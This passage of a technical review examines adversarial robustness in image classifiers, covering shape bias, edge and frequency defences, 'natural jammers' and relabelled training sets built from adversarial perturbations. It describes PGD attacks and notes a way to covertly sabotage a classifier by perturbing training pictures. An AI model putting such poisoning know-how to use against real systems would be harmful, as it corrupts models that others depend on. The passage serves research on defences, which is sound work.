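On clothing and faces, where the important edges are clear, the edge system did as well as adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the two looked equal after ten steps of the attack. After another thirty steps, the edge system's accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8 on ImageNet, while accuracy with adversarial training hardly changed. More steps might lower the edge system's accuracy further.

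On the photographs, there was also a trade-off between keeping information and resisting attack. With the modified Canny detector alone, the CIFAR-10 system was 68% accurate on ordinary pictures and 36% under attack. With edges extracted by a small CNN, it was 87% accurate on ordinary pictures but only 1% under attack. Sun and colleagues combined the two methods to get the results in the table.

Borji instead added the edge map to the colour picture as an extra input and trained the network adversarially on both. The system computes the edges afresh from each picture it receives. Under a 40-step PGD attack with changes limited to 8 levels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 45% with the picture alone to 66% with the edge map added.

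But the main attack perturbed the picture and the edge map together, without going through the edge detector. The network had learned to rely on the edge map, which the attacker could not effectively change because the system discarded the perturbed map and made a new one. Without that replacement, accuracy was only 16%, well below that of the network without edges.

Borji did test attacks that approximated the edge detector with a neural network, and they mostly failed against Canny edges. But the network may have approximated the detector poorly, and Borji tested these attacks on simpler edge-only classifiers. Sun and colleagues used a more direct approximation, which cut the accuracy of their own Canny system from 88% to 40%. Borji's 66% is therefore best read as an upper limit. The gains were also much smaller when Borji added edges to two faster published versions of adversarial training.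 CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack rose from 38% to 42% with one and from 44.9% to 45.2% with the other.

Qiu and colleagues also proposed a defence that combines three specialised parts of a network, one for shape, one for texture and one for both. Under Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step attack, which could change each pixel value by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, the defence kept 59% accuracy, against 35% for a standard ResNet-50. A version with three identical parts kept 57%, so specialising in shape and texture contributed little. A single-step attack is also a weak test. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, a standard network's accuracy was 6.5% after one step and 0% after ten.

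### Forty-eight versions of one network

Most of these studies compare only a few networks, which may differ in several ways at once. Gavrikov and Keuper collected 48 ResNet-50 models that differed only in their training on ImageNet, and used the same half-level PGD attack on each. Keeping the architecture fixed matters because changing it can affect shape bias and robustness separately.

Among the models without adversarial training, shape bias did not correlate significantly with accuracy under attack. It correlated only with accuracy on unusual depictions of objects, such as sketches and cartoons. Across all 48 models, those with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary photographs.

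The table below shows some of the models from Gavrikov and Keuper's full results. The last column divides accuracy under attack by ordinary accuracy.

| Training | Shape bias | Ordinary accuracy | Under attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21% | 76% | 18% | 24% |
| Stylised pictures only | 81% | 60% | 12% | 20% |
| Varied random alterations (PRIME) | 32% | 77% | 31% | 40% |
| Mixed and noisy pictures (NoisyMix) | 32% | 77% | 51% | 66% |
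| Noisy pictures | 51% | 67% | 48% | 72% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.5 levels | 37% | 74% | 65% | 88% |
| Adversarial, budget 2 levels | 54% | 69% | 65% | 94% |
| Adversarial, budget 8 levels | 72% | 55% | 53% | 96% |

A high shape bias is neither necessary nor sufficient for resisting this attack. PRIME and NoisyMix have the same shape bias and nearly the same ordinary accuracy, but under attack one keeps 31% accuracy and the other 51%. The model trained with the smallest adversarial budget still classifies cue-conflict pictures more by texture than by shape, but is far harder to fool than the model trained only on stylised images, which classifies them mostly by shape.

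Among the adversarially trained models, Gavrikov and Keuper report that accuracy under attack is highest when shape bias is around 50%, and lower when shape bias is above or below that. They suggest that a balance of shape and texture may work best.

The last column suggests a simpler explanation for the fall on the right-hand side, which is worse ordinary classification rather than greater fragility. The share of accuracy that a model keeps under attack continues to rise with the training budget, from 88% to 96%. The model trained with 8 levels loses almost nothing to the attack, but its accuracy is only 55% to begin with. A half-level attack is also far too weak to show what training with 8 levels achieves. In Zhang and Zhu's Caltech-256 test, which used an 8-level attack, the models trained with larger per-pixel budgets did best.

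One comparison does favour shape. Gavrikov and Keuper included three models trained on cue-conflict pictures. Under attack, the version designed to favour shape was 25% accurate, and the version designed to favour texture was 17% accurate. Both were trained on such pictures, so that alone can't explain the difference. But the shape version gained about seven percentage points over the standard model, while adversarial training with the same half-level budget as the attack gained 47.

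### Why robustness brings shape but shape does not bring robustness

In terms of Goh's formula, stylised training lowers the correlation between texture and the label but does little about non-robustness, so the network's measurements of shape can still be fragile. Adversarial training penalises non-robustness directly, whether a feature measures shape or texture.

The CNN edge detectors show how a network can measure shape in a fragile way. An outline may be easy for a person to see and hard to erase, but the network's estimate of its position depends on small differences between neighbouring pixels. An attacker can change that estimate without changing the outline. A network that uses shape may therefore not respond to it consistently.

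In the other direction, the most likely explanation is that shape survives perturbations that destroy much fine texture. A perturbation of a few levels can overwhelm the faint grain of fur but can't erase a dark dog's outline against snow. A network that has to stop using the grain will rely more on what remains, which includes many outlines. Whether the effect really depends on fine detail is a question about spatial frequency.

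Shape bias and robustness may rise together because both increase when training makes faint pixel patterns unreliable. Results from models trained on noisy pictures support this explanation. Random noise isn't designed to fool the network and carries no information about shape, but it also makes those patterns unreliable. Training on it raised shape bias from 21% to 51% and accuracy under attack from 18% to 48%. This is still a correlation between training methods, and Gavrikov and Keuper warn that their adversarially trained models are very similar, since only the attack differed between them.

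This explanation also predicts that adversarial training will keep any evidence that a small perturbation could not easily erase, whether or not it belongs to the object. Examples include the fingers around a tench and a broad blue sky behind an aeroplane. The 40 extra sky units in the robust AlexNet fit this prediction, although Chen and colleagues did not test whether the network used them to recognise aeroplanes.

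## Frequency filtering: are non-robust features just fine texture?

Adversarial training probably pushes classifiers towards shape because a small perturbation can overwhelm faint, fine detail. Many researchers go further and identify non-robust features with fine texture. *The Shape of Events* (2026), for example, attributes the vulnerability of CNNs to their use of high-frequency texture, and says that attacks such as PGD target small high-frequency components.

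If non-robust features were just fine texture, adversarial perturbations would consist mostly of fine detail, and removing fine detail from a picture would protect the classifier. The detail should also affect the classifier wherever it appears, since moving a texture doesn't change it. Researchers can test these predictions by separating a picture into coarse and fine parts.

### How to split a picture by frequency

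Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, which are stripes of every width and direction, each with its own strength and position. The Fourier transform, written $\mathcal{F}$, calculates the strength and position of every wave. Researchers usually arrange the results on a grid with the broadest waves in the middle, so that a wave's distance from the middle is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the picture. A *low-pass filter* keeps the waves within a radius $r$, sets the others to zero and converts the result back into a picture:

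$$x_{\text{low}} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M_r \cdot \mathcal{F}(x)\big),$$

where $M_r$ is 1 inside the circle and 0 outside it. A *high-pass filter* keeps the waves outside the circle instead, and the two filtered pictures add up to the original.

The effect of a given radius depends on the image's size in pixels. In a 224-pixel ImageNet photograph, $r = 50$ removes waves with cycles narrower than about 4.5 pixels, and $r = 30$ removes those narrower than about 7.5. A row of a CIFAR-10 picture has only 32 pixels and can hold at most 16 cycles, so a filter with $r = 30$ would leave the picture unchanged. Detail that is high-frequency in CIFAR-10 would be fairly coarse in an ImageNet photograph.

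### Learning from detail that people can barely see

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and split test pictures into low- and high-frequency parts at $r = 12$. They give eight examples in which the network classified the original and its high-frequency part correctly but misclassified the low-frequency part. To a person, the low-frequency part looks almost identical to the original, and the high-frequency part is barely visible. Wang and colleagues proposed that adversarial perturbations exploit this reliance on detail that people don't notice.

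They selected those eight pictures to illustrate the point, and their other results show that low frequencies matter more. A network trained only on low-pass pictures was 62% accurate on ordinary test pictures with $r = 4$ and 75% with $r = 12$. A network trained only on high-pass pictures scored 20% and 10% respectively, compared with 10% for guessing. The high-pass scores understate how useful high frequencies can be, because the ordinary test pictures also contained strong low-frequency patterns that were absent from that network's training pictures.

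In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) filtered both the training and test pictures. On ImageNet, networks reached more than 50% accuracy using only high frequencies that were nearly invisible to people. With severe low-pass filtering, they still reached more than 30% on pictures that looked like blobs of colour. Both high and low frequencies therefore contain useful features. Yin and colleagues had to amplify the high-pass pictures to show them in print, so people miss these patterns at least partly because they are faint. We can't tell from this whether people could recognise the patterns after amplification.

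In the published discussion of Ilyas and colleagues' paper, critics cited this result as evidence that adversarial vulnerability is one case of a wider problem, in which networks use any pattern that correlates with the label and fail when something corrupts it. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the result complemented their own, because it was another case of a network using features that seem incomprehensible to people.

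The critics also argued that adversarial training only replaces some fragile patterns with others. Yin and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 partly support this. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 68% to 83% on pictures with shot noise, a grainy corruption with a lot of high-frequency content. But it lowered accuracy from 90% to 73% on pictures with artificial fog, which mostly alters low frequencies.

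But frequency did not fully explain fog's effect on accuracy. Yin and colleagues trained another network on random noise that had the same average strength as fog at every frequency, but was not arranged in the picture the way fog is. In the thickest fog, this network's accuracy was 46%, compared with 74% for the standard network.

### Which frequencies attacks use

Yin and colleagues also measured the frequencies in PGD perturbations. Perturbations made to fool a standard network were about equally strong at all frequencies. They look high-frequency compared with photographs, which are much stronger at low frequencies. Perturbations made to fool an adversarially trained network were strongest at low frequencies, as photographs are.

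The standard network was also sensitive to added waves of nearly every frequency except the very lowest. This explains why JPEG compression failed as a defence. It discards fine detail, but an attacker can use coarser patterns instead. Wang and colleagues also had limited success when they smoothed a standard network's first-layer filters to resemble those of a robust model. Against PGD attacks with a budget of about 8 levels, smoothing raised accuracy from 0.3% to 8.6%, while adversarial training achieved 40%. Smoothing also lowered ordinary accuracy from 86% to 63%.

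Much of the early evidence came from CIFAR-10, but Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) found in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that it does not generalise. They calculated how strongly each frequency in a perturbation affected a network's output. For standard networks, the most influential frequencies were high on CIFAR-10 but low to middle on ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet. The pattern held with another architecture and with a perturbation budget set for the whole image. It also held when they shrank the ImageNet pictures, so picture size alone doesn't explain the difference.

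Maiya and colleagues then removed some frequencies from the training pictures. Dropping 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Dropping nearly all of the highest quarter had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10. This suggests that a standard ImageNet network doesn't need the finest detail, even though Yin and colleagues showed that a network can learn from high frequencies alone.

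The frequencies in an adversarial perturbation depend on the network as well as the pictures. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that perturbations contained more low-frequency patterns when the network itself relied more on low frequencies. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its training data, training method and architecture. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), perturbations for a standard vision transformer trained on ImageNet had a lot of middle-frequency content, and less high-frequency content than those for a standard CIFAR-10 network.

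*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that attacks on CLIP, a vision-language model, depend on middle and high frequencies. Removing these frequencies caused an abrupt change in CLIP's internal response to attacked pictures but hardly affected its response to ordinary ones. Yet *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that attacks on vision-language models succeeded whether they used only low frequencies, only high frequencies or both. Both results can hold if attacks tend to use finer patterns when any frequency is available but still succeed without them. In that case, blocking the middle and high frequencies wouldn't make a network robust.

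### The frequencies that people use

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) measured which frequencies people and networks need. They converted ImageNet photographs to greyscale, reduced the contrast to 20% and added noise confined to one of seven frequency bands. Each band was an octave wide, so its highest frequency was double its lowest. Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. If a little noise in a band spoils recognition, the person or network must be relying on that band.

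People relied on a band only one octave wide, at roughly 28 to 56 cycles across the picture. In a 224-pixel photograph, each cycle is 4 to 8 pixels wide, so people were using fairly fine detail. Noise in the broad layout hardly affected them. This counts against any theory in which people rely on coarse shapes and networks rely on fine texture.

The networks' bands were wider than the human band and extended both above and below it. Their widths ranged from 2.3 octaves for a vision transformer to almost 6 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Networks with narrower bands tended to have a higher shape bias. Together, a band's width, its centre and the network's peak sensitivity to noise accounted for 51% of the variation in shape bias.

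For robustness, the relationship was reversed. Among adversarially trained networks, the same three measurements accounted for 66% of the variation in accuracy under attack, but the more robust networks had *wider* bands. Subramanian and colleagues' own correlation therefore gives little support to their suggestion that narrowing a network's band to match the human one might make it more robust.

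Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the suggestion in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They started with networks trained to match recordings of human brain activity, because this training makes networks harder to fool. Across these networks and their controls, the more robust networks almost always relied more on the human band (rank correlation 0.98).

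They then trained new networks to rely on the human band. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they randomly shifted the waves outside that band, which kept each wave's strength but destroyed the patterns that the waves formed together. The networks came to rely more on the human band, but they became easier to fool. Training networks to rely on low frequencies instead made them slightly more robust at best, although it changed their use of frequencies far more than matching them to brain recordings had. So the brain-matched networks' use of frequencies is probably a side effect of whatever makes them robust.

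### Photographs that only the robust model gets right

All these experiments treat non-robust features as helpful unless an attacker manipulates them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, argue that such features can also mislead a standard network on unaltered photographs. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained adversarially with a whole-image budget of 1, and divided the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs into four sets according to whether each network classified them correctly.

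| Set | Standard model | Robust model | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Right | Right | 33,071 | 66.1% |
| Spurious | Right | Wrong | 5,002 | 10.0% |
| Jammed | Wrong | Right | 2,140 | 4.3% |
| Uninformative | Wrong | Wrong | 9,787 | 19.6% |

They attribute both the standard model's correct answers on the Spurious photographs and its mistakes on the Jammed ones to non-robust features. They call a non-robust pattern that points to the wrong class a *natural jammer*.

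Zhang and colleagues first applied low-pass filters and retested the standard model. Its accuracy on the Spurious Set fell from 100% to 23.7% at $r = 30$. With a milder filter, $r = 50$, its accuracy on the Jammed Set rose from 0% to 31.8%, and its accuracy on the Common Set was still 85.1%.

They conclude that the standard model's correct answers on the Spurious Set rely entirely on high-frequency shortcuts. But a filter with $r = 30$ also removes nearly all of the frequency band that people use in Subramanian and colleagues' experiment, so some of the lost detail may have been evidence that a person would use too.

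The rise on the Jammed Set is more surprising, because removing information made the network more accurate. The filter with $r = 50$ corrected the network's answers on about 680 Jammed photographs and made it misclassify about 4,900 Common ones. So even if high frequencies do mislead the standard model, they help it much more often.

Cropping had a similar effect. When Zhang and colleagues cropped the photographs and enlarged what remained, the standard model's accuracy rose on the Jammed Set and fell on the Spurious Set. They then cropped just 2% and sorted all the photographs again using both models' new answers. Of the 2,140 Jammed photographs, 738 (about a third) left the set, and 873 others joined it.

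Whether a photograph was jammed also depended on the particular pair of networks. Two Jammed Sets based on different architectures typically shared less than 15% of their combined photographs.

To find out whether the fine detail was misleading by itself, Zhang and colleagues transplanted it. They combined the low frequencies of a Common photograph $x_c$ with the high frequencies of a Jammed photograph $x_j$:

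$$x_{\text{hybrid}} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M_r \cdot \mathcal{F}(x_c) + (1 - M_r) \cdot \mathcal{F}(x_j)\big), \qquad r = 50.$$

Suppose the standard model mistakes a photograph of a cat for a fox. If the cat's fine detail is enough to suggest "fox", grafting it onto a host photograph, such as one of a truck, should sometimes make the model answer "fox" there too. This happened in only 0.17% of random pairs. Even that may be mostly coincidence, because with 1,000 classes, the host photograph will actually belong to the class the model wrongly gave the Jammed photograph in about 0.1% of pairs.

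Zhang and colleagues conclude that jamming requires *spectral-spatial locking*, in which high-frequency detail misleads the network only when it lines up with particular structures in the picture. However, both models had classified all the host photographs correctly, so these photographs probably contained strong evidence for the right class. The transplanted detail might have raised the score for the wrong class, but not enough to beat the right one. Also, removing the high frequencies corrected only about a third of the errors on Jammed photographs, so most of the transplants may not have contained the cause of the error.

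### Could the choice of photographs explain the recovery?

The standard model starts at 0% on the Jammed Set by definition, so its accuracy there can't fall. Suppose 1,000 photographs are so borderline that any small change leaves the network with a 50% chance of being right. If we pick out the 500 it gets wrong and change them slightly, it will now get about 250 of them right. Accuracy on those 500 rises from 0% to about 50%, even though they contained no misleading pattern to remove. Likewise, accuracy can't rise on photographs chosen because the network got them right.

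Requiring the robust model to be right makes this more likely, because it excludes many photographs that are too hard for any network. But the robust model's correct answer doesn't show why the standard model failed.

Disagreements of this kind don't require a robust model. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared two ResNet-50s that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. The networks were 76.5% and 76.2% accurate on ImageNet, and exactly one of them was right on 8.5% of the pictures. Each network was therefore wrong on about 4.1% to 4.4% of the pictures while the other was right, which is similar to the Jammed Set's 4.3%.

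So a set the size of the Jammed Set can arise by chance between two standard networks. Its photographs could still differ in kind from those on which two standard networks disagree, and filtering the latter would test this. If accuracy on them also rose from 0% to about 32%, the recovery would not be evidence about non-robust features in particular. If it rose much less, Zhang and colleagues' explanation would be far more convincing.

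The controls in *Natural Jammers* test whether the processing itself changes the model's answers. When Zhang and colleagues split Jammed photographs by frequency and put them back together, the standard model repeated its original wrong answer 99.9% of the time. The recovery after cropping appeared with all six resizing methods they tried, and also when they painted over a 2% border instead of cropping it. These checks rule out processing errors as the cause, but they don't rule out selection, because every check used photographs chosen in the same way.

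The painted border gives some support to the selection explanation. Painting the border leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged, so any fine detail there still lines up with the object. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of the misleading patterns lie near the edges, which could explain the recovery. But the recovery would also be expected if many Jammed photographs were borderline cases, where almost any small change could alter the classification.

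### Fine texture, coarse patterns and position

Equating non-robust features with fine texture works best for CIFAR-10, where attacks on standard networks rely mostly on high frequencies. Even there, some of the high-frequency patterns could be small contours. On ImageNet, low to middle frequencies matter most to an attack. Patterns at these frequencies are too coarse to be fine texture, but they could be coarse texture or parts of a shape.

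Texture in Gatys and colleagues' sense should not depend on where its details are. The grafting result is evidence that natural jammers are not texture in this sense, because their detail had almost no effect on other photographs. It is weaker evidence that the detail has to line up with a particular object. A more direct test would shift the high-frequency part of a Jammed photograph by a few pixels while keeping the low-frequency part in place. If the wrong answer disappeared more often than it does for photographs on which two standard networks disagree, it probably depended on the position of the detail.

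## Relabelled training sets: what can be learned from non-robust features alone

Ilyas and colleagues changed the pictures that a classifier learned from, whereas the filtering and grafting experiments changed the pictures that a trained classifier had to recognise. They built training sets in which, as far as they could arrange it, only non-robust features predicted the label, and trained new networks on them. If such a network can classify ordinary photographs, the non-robust features must contain real information about the classes. They also built a training set that kept mainly robust features. The pictures came from CIFAR-10 and from Restricted ImageNet, which merges 203 of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect.

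### A training set of robust features

Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the unwanted ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust model as a guide. They trained it adversarially on CIFAR-10 with a whole-image budget of 0.5, and took its responses in the last layer before the decision, $g(x)$, as the features it uses. Suppose the picture to replace, $x$, shows a frog. They picked another training picture at random, say of a truck, and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps to bring the robust model's responses as close as possible to its responses to the frog:

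$$\min_{x_r}\ \|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2 .$$

The result, $x_r$, goes into the new *robustified* set with the label "frog". Anything in the truck picture that the robust model doesn't use should stay roughly the same, and it has no connection with the label because the starting picture was chosen at random. The total change over the steps has no size limit, and the robustified pictures look similar to the ones they replace.

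A control set was built in the same way from the responses of a standard model. Its pictures look more like the random starting pictures, so a person would see, for example, a truck labelled "frog".

The table shows how well networks classified the ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures, with and without a PGD attack. The budgets cover the whole image.

| Training | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
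|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, robustified set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

The network trained on the robustified set had no adversarial training, but it kept 48% accuracy under an attack that left the ordinary network with less than 5%. Vulnerability therefore depends on the training pictures as well as the training method. Other architectures gave the same results, so the new pictures don't merely encode the parameters of the model used to make them.

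However, the gain in robustness is limited and shrinks quickly as the budget grows. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, used AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks, to test a network trained on a robustified set. The network's accuracy was 12% with a budget of 4 levels per pixel. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found that such a network had 42% accuracy at 3 levels but only 2% at 8, where an adversarially trained network had 62%.

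Li and colleagues conclude that robust features alone can't make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues instead attribute the network's lack of robustness to the robustified training set. They repeated the matching procedure using the responses of the network trained on that set. The resulting pictures resembled the random pictures they started from, as they do when the procedure uses a standard model. This suggests that the network had learned non-robust features that remained in the robustified pictures, so the set is better described as low in non-robust features than as free of them.

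### Labels that match only the perturbation

To isolate non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues used adversarial perturbations. They chose a new class for each training picture, perturbed the picture so that a standard model classified it as that class, and changed the label to match. For example, a picture of a bird that the model classifies as a cat after the perturbation is labelled "cat", although it still looks like a bird. They limited the perturbation's total size across the image to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet. If the change is spread evenly, either limit allows about 2 levels per colour value.

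The relabelled training set has two versions. In the random version, every class is equally likely to be the new label, including the true one, so what a person sees in a picture has no connection with its label. In the fixed version, each class is given the label of the next one in the list, so all birds are labelled "cat", all cats are labelled "deer", and so on.

New networks then learned from these sets in the standard way. The table gives their accuracy on the original, correctly labelled test pictures.

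| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the networks learned a good deal about real photographs from both relabelled sets. They also scored 55% (random) and 44% (fixed) on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers collected.

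The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because the classes are uneven. Dogs account for 118 of the 203 original classes, so a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58% if each original class had the same number of test pictures. The new labels did not favour that answer, since in the fixed version the dogs become "cat". Still, 64.4% is less impressive than it would be with nine equal classes.

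Nakkiran pointed out that the fixed version also implies a way to sabotage a classifier. An attacker could perturb every training picture towards the next class and leave all the labels correct, so anyone who checked the training set by eye would find nothing wrong. By the same logic, a network trained on those pictures should give shifted answers, such as "bird" for a cat, 43.7% of the time.

### Leaked robust features, and why the fixed labels are the stronger test

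A perturbation towards "cat" may also slightly strengthen robust features of cats. The robust feature in the earlier example equals 1 for every cat and $-1$ for every dog, and a perturbation can move it by only 0.1. Random labels reduce its correlation with the label to 0, but the perturbation moves its value in every picture by 0.1 towards the new label, which raises the correlation to 0.1. The feature is therefore weakly useful in a set that was meant to exclude robust features.

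With fixed labels, this can't help the network. If every cat becomes "dog" and every dog becomes "cat", the feature starts with a correlation of $-1$, and the perturbation raises it only to $-0.9$. A network that relied on it would learn to label real cats as dogs. Engstrom and colleagues wrote that this concern was one of the main reasons for building the fixed-label version.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much a classifier could learn from leaked robust features on CIFAR-10. Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier, one for each class. Each feature is a weighted sum of pixels, so one can prove how it behaves under any perturbation within a whole-image budget of 0.25. A linear classifier trained on the random-label set with these ten features alone scored 23.5% on the ordinary test pictures. One trained the same way on the fixed-label set scored 6.81%,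 which is worse than guessing.

Goh gives these results as 23.5% "out of 88%" and 6.81% "out of 44%". The 44% matches the 43.7% for CIFAR-10 in the original table, but the 88% matches the 87.9% for Restricted ImageNet, a different dataset. The corresponding figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%. The control set built from a standard model's responses also gave about 88% on CIFAR-10 (87.7%), but Goh didn't use that set. The right total is therefore almost certainly 63.3%, which makes the possible leak 37% of the accuracy instead of the 27% implied by Goh's figures.

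Goh calls 23.5% a weak lower bound, because more complicated robust features might leak as well. It is a bound on what a network could learn from robust features in the set, and doesn't show that the network with 63.3% accuracy relied on them. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust model to compute the perturbations for a random-label set, a new network still reached 25.2%, which is consistent with some leakage because such perturbations should contain few useful non-robust features.

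The fixed version avoids this problem. The network could fit its training labels by using the perturbations or by learning to label anything that looks like a bird "cat". On the test pictures, 43.7% of its predictions matched the true class and 16.2% matched the shifted class, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from the visible birds and cats. When Ilyas and colleagues built the training set with a robust model instead, only 5.8% of the predictions matched the true class and 65.5% matched the shifted class.

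Nakkiran repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network and larger perturbations, and the new network relied more on the visible objects. With a per-pixel budget of 8 levels, 23.7% of its predictions matched the true class and 40.4% matched the shifted one. Its accuracy was still more than twice what guessing would give, even though the visible objects could only have lowered it. This supports the claim that the perturbations contain useful information, but not the stronger claim that networks generally rely on it more than on the visible objects.

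### Perturbations that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran also showed that a perturbation can fool a network without containing anything useful to another one. The method starts with the network under attack, $f$, and ten others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, which have the same architecture and different random starting parameters. For a picture $x$ with true class $y$ and target class $t$, the attack lowers

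$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y).$$

The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the right one. Nakkiran then tried the perturbations on a newly trained network not used in the attack, and used them to build a fixed-label training set. The table gives the results for perturbations of up to 8 levels per pixel.

| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's method |
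|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Transfers to a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the set: true class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the set: shifted class | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations almost never transferred to other networks, and a network trained on the perturbed images learned the shifted labels from the visible objects. The difference from standard perturbations was similar with a whole-image budget of 2.5. Standard perturbations transferred 82.5% of the time and Nakkiran's 1.7%. Networks trained on the two sets reached 33.2% and 2.8% accuracy on the true classes, respectively.

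The low accuracy could mean that the perturbations contain little evidence for the target class, or that they also contain extra evidence for the original class, which the attack rewards too. A perturbed bird may contain extra non-robust evidence for "bird", which would help a new network to learn that birds are called "cat". Assigning the labels at random separates the two explanations, because evidence for the original class then has no connection with the label. Crawford and colleagues built both versions with Nakkiran's method and got 11.3% accuracy with random labels and 7.8% with fixed ones. Ordinary perturbations gave 62.0% and 33.4% respectively. Since 11.3% is close to guessing, the perturbations made with Nakkiran's method contained almost nothing that a new network could use to recognise the target class.

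Engstrom and colleagues argued that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between perturbations transferring to other models and containing useful features. Ilyas and colleagues had trained five architectures on a fixed-label set made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from the set were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues said Nakkiran's set fits this trend, because its perturbations don't transfer and models don't learn useful features from them.

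A correlation across five architectures is weak evidence by itself, but the explanation is plausible. If two networks learn the same non-robust feature from the photographs, a perturbation that reverses the feature should fool both, and a new network should be able to learn the feature from the perturbations. Neither should happen if the perturbation exploits a peculiarity of one network.

In the same discussion, Eric Wallace objected that the new network might only be copying the old one, a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues replied that it can't be copying parameters, because the experiment works even when the two networks have different architectures. They argued that if it is copying features, those features must be useful for classifying real photographs, which is what they had set out to show.

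### Sorting perturbations by what other networks make of them

Crawford and colleagues turned the idea that transfer reveals shared features into a measurement. They trained four more networks in the same way as the attacked one, with different random starting parameters, and averaged their outputs, written $\tilde f$. The score for an original picture $x$ and its perturbed version $x'$ is

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\ \tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho_{y,y'}},$$

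where $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The denominator is the average distance between ordinary pictures of the two classes involved. Suppose a perturbation makes the attacked network call a cat a dog. A score of 1 means that the other networks' outputs changed as much as they typically do between a real cat and a real dog. A score near 0 means that their outputs hardly changed. Crawford and colleagues call such cases *adversarial bugs*.

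The table shows the share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1.

| Budget per pixel | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 64.3% | |
| 3 levels | 39.6% | |
| 5 levels | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8 levels | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 levels | | 24.5% |
| 32 levels | | 3.5% |

Very small perturbations that fool a standard model mostly exploit flaws specific to that model. At 8 pixel levels, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, nearly all of them also affect the other networks. Nakkiran's perturbations show that model-specific flaws still exist at this size, but ordinary PGD rarely exploits them. Against a robust model, both kinds of attack need larger perturbations.

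Bugs are also easy to disrupt. Crawford and colleagues altered perturbed pictures with the same random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes they had used in training. The attacked network kept its wrong answer for 95% of the ordinary PGD perturbations but only 4% of those made by Nakkiran's method. With Nakkiran's perturbations, it went back to the correct answer in 86% of cases.

Training also affects the two weaknesses differently. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters that still work well after being changed slightly, reduced the share of bugs at 1 level from 64% to 28%. But the average perturbation needed to alter the shared features was about 3 levels with or without it, compared with 13 for an adversarially trained network.

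Crawford and colleagues call the shared patterns "data features", but their measure can't fully separate the effects of the data from those of the training method. All five networks have the same architecture and learned from the same labels in the same way, so a weakness that this setup always produces would score highly even if it had little to do with the photographs. The relabelled sets are better evidence on this point, because a network that learned only a shared weakness shouldn't be able to classify real pictures.

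### Learning without labels

Li and colleagues argue that a feature is truly useful only if it helps under several ways of learning, as the features people use presumably would. They considered ordinary training with labels and three objectives that need no labels. Contrastive learning, which SimCLR uses, rewards a network for responding similarly to altered versions of the same picture. Masked image modelling trains a network to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion models learn to remove noise. After training a network on each objective, the researchers added a simple classifier that learned from the labels, and measured its accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

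Li and colleagues did this with the original pictures, a robustified set, and a non-robust set built from a standard model's responses. A constructed set's relative usefulness is the accuracy it gives divided by the accuracy from the original pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest value across the four objectives was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, the non-robust set scored 0.645 with ordinary labelled training but 0.141 with a diffusion model. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning, and compare them to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that leads a classifier to a particular answer.

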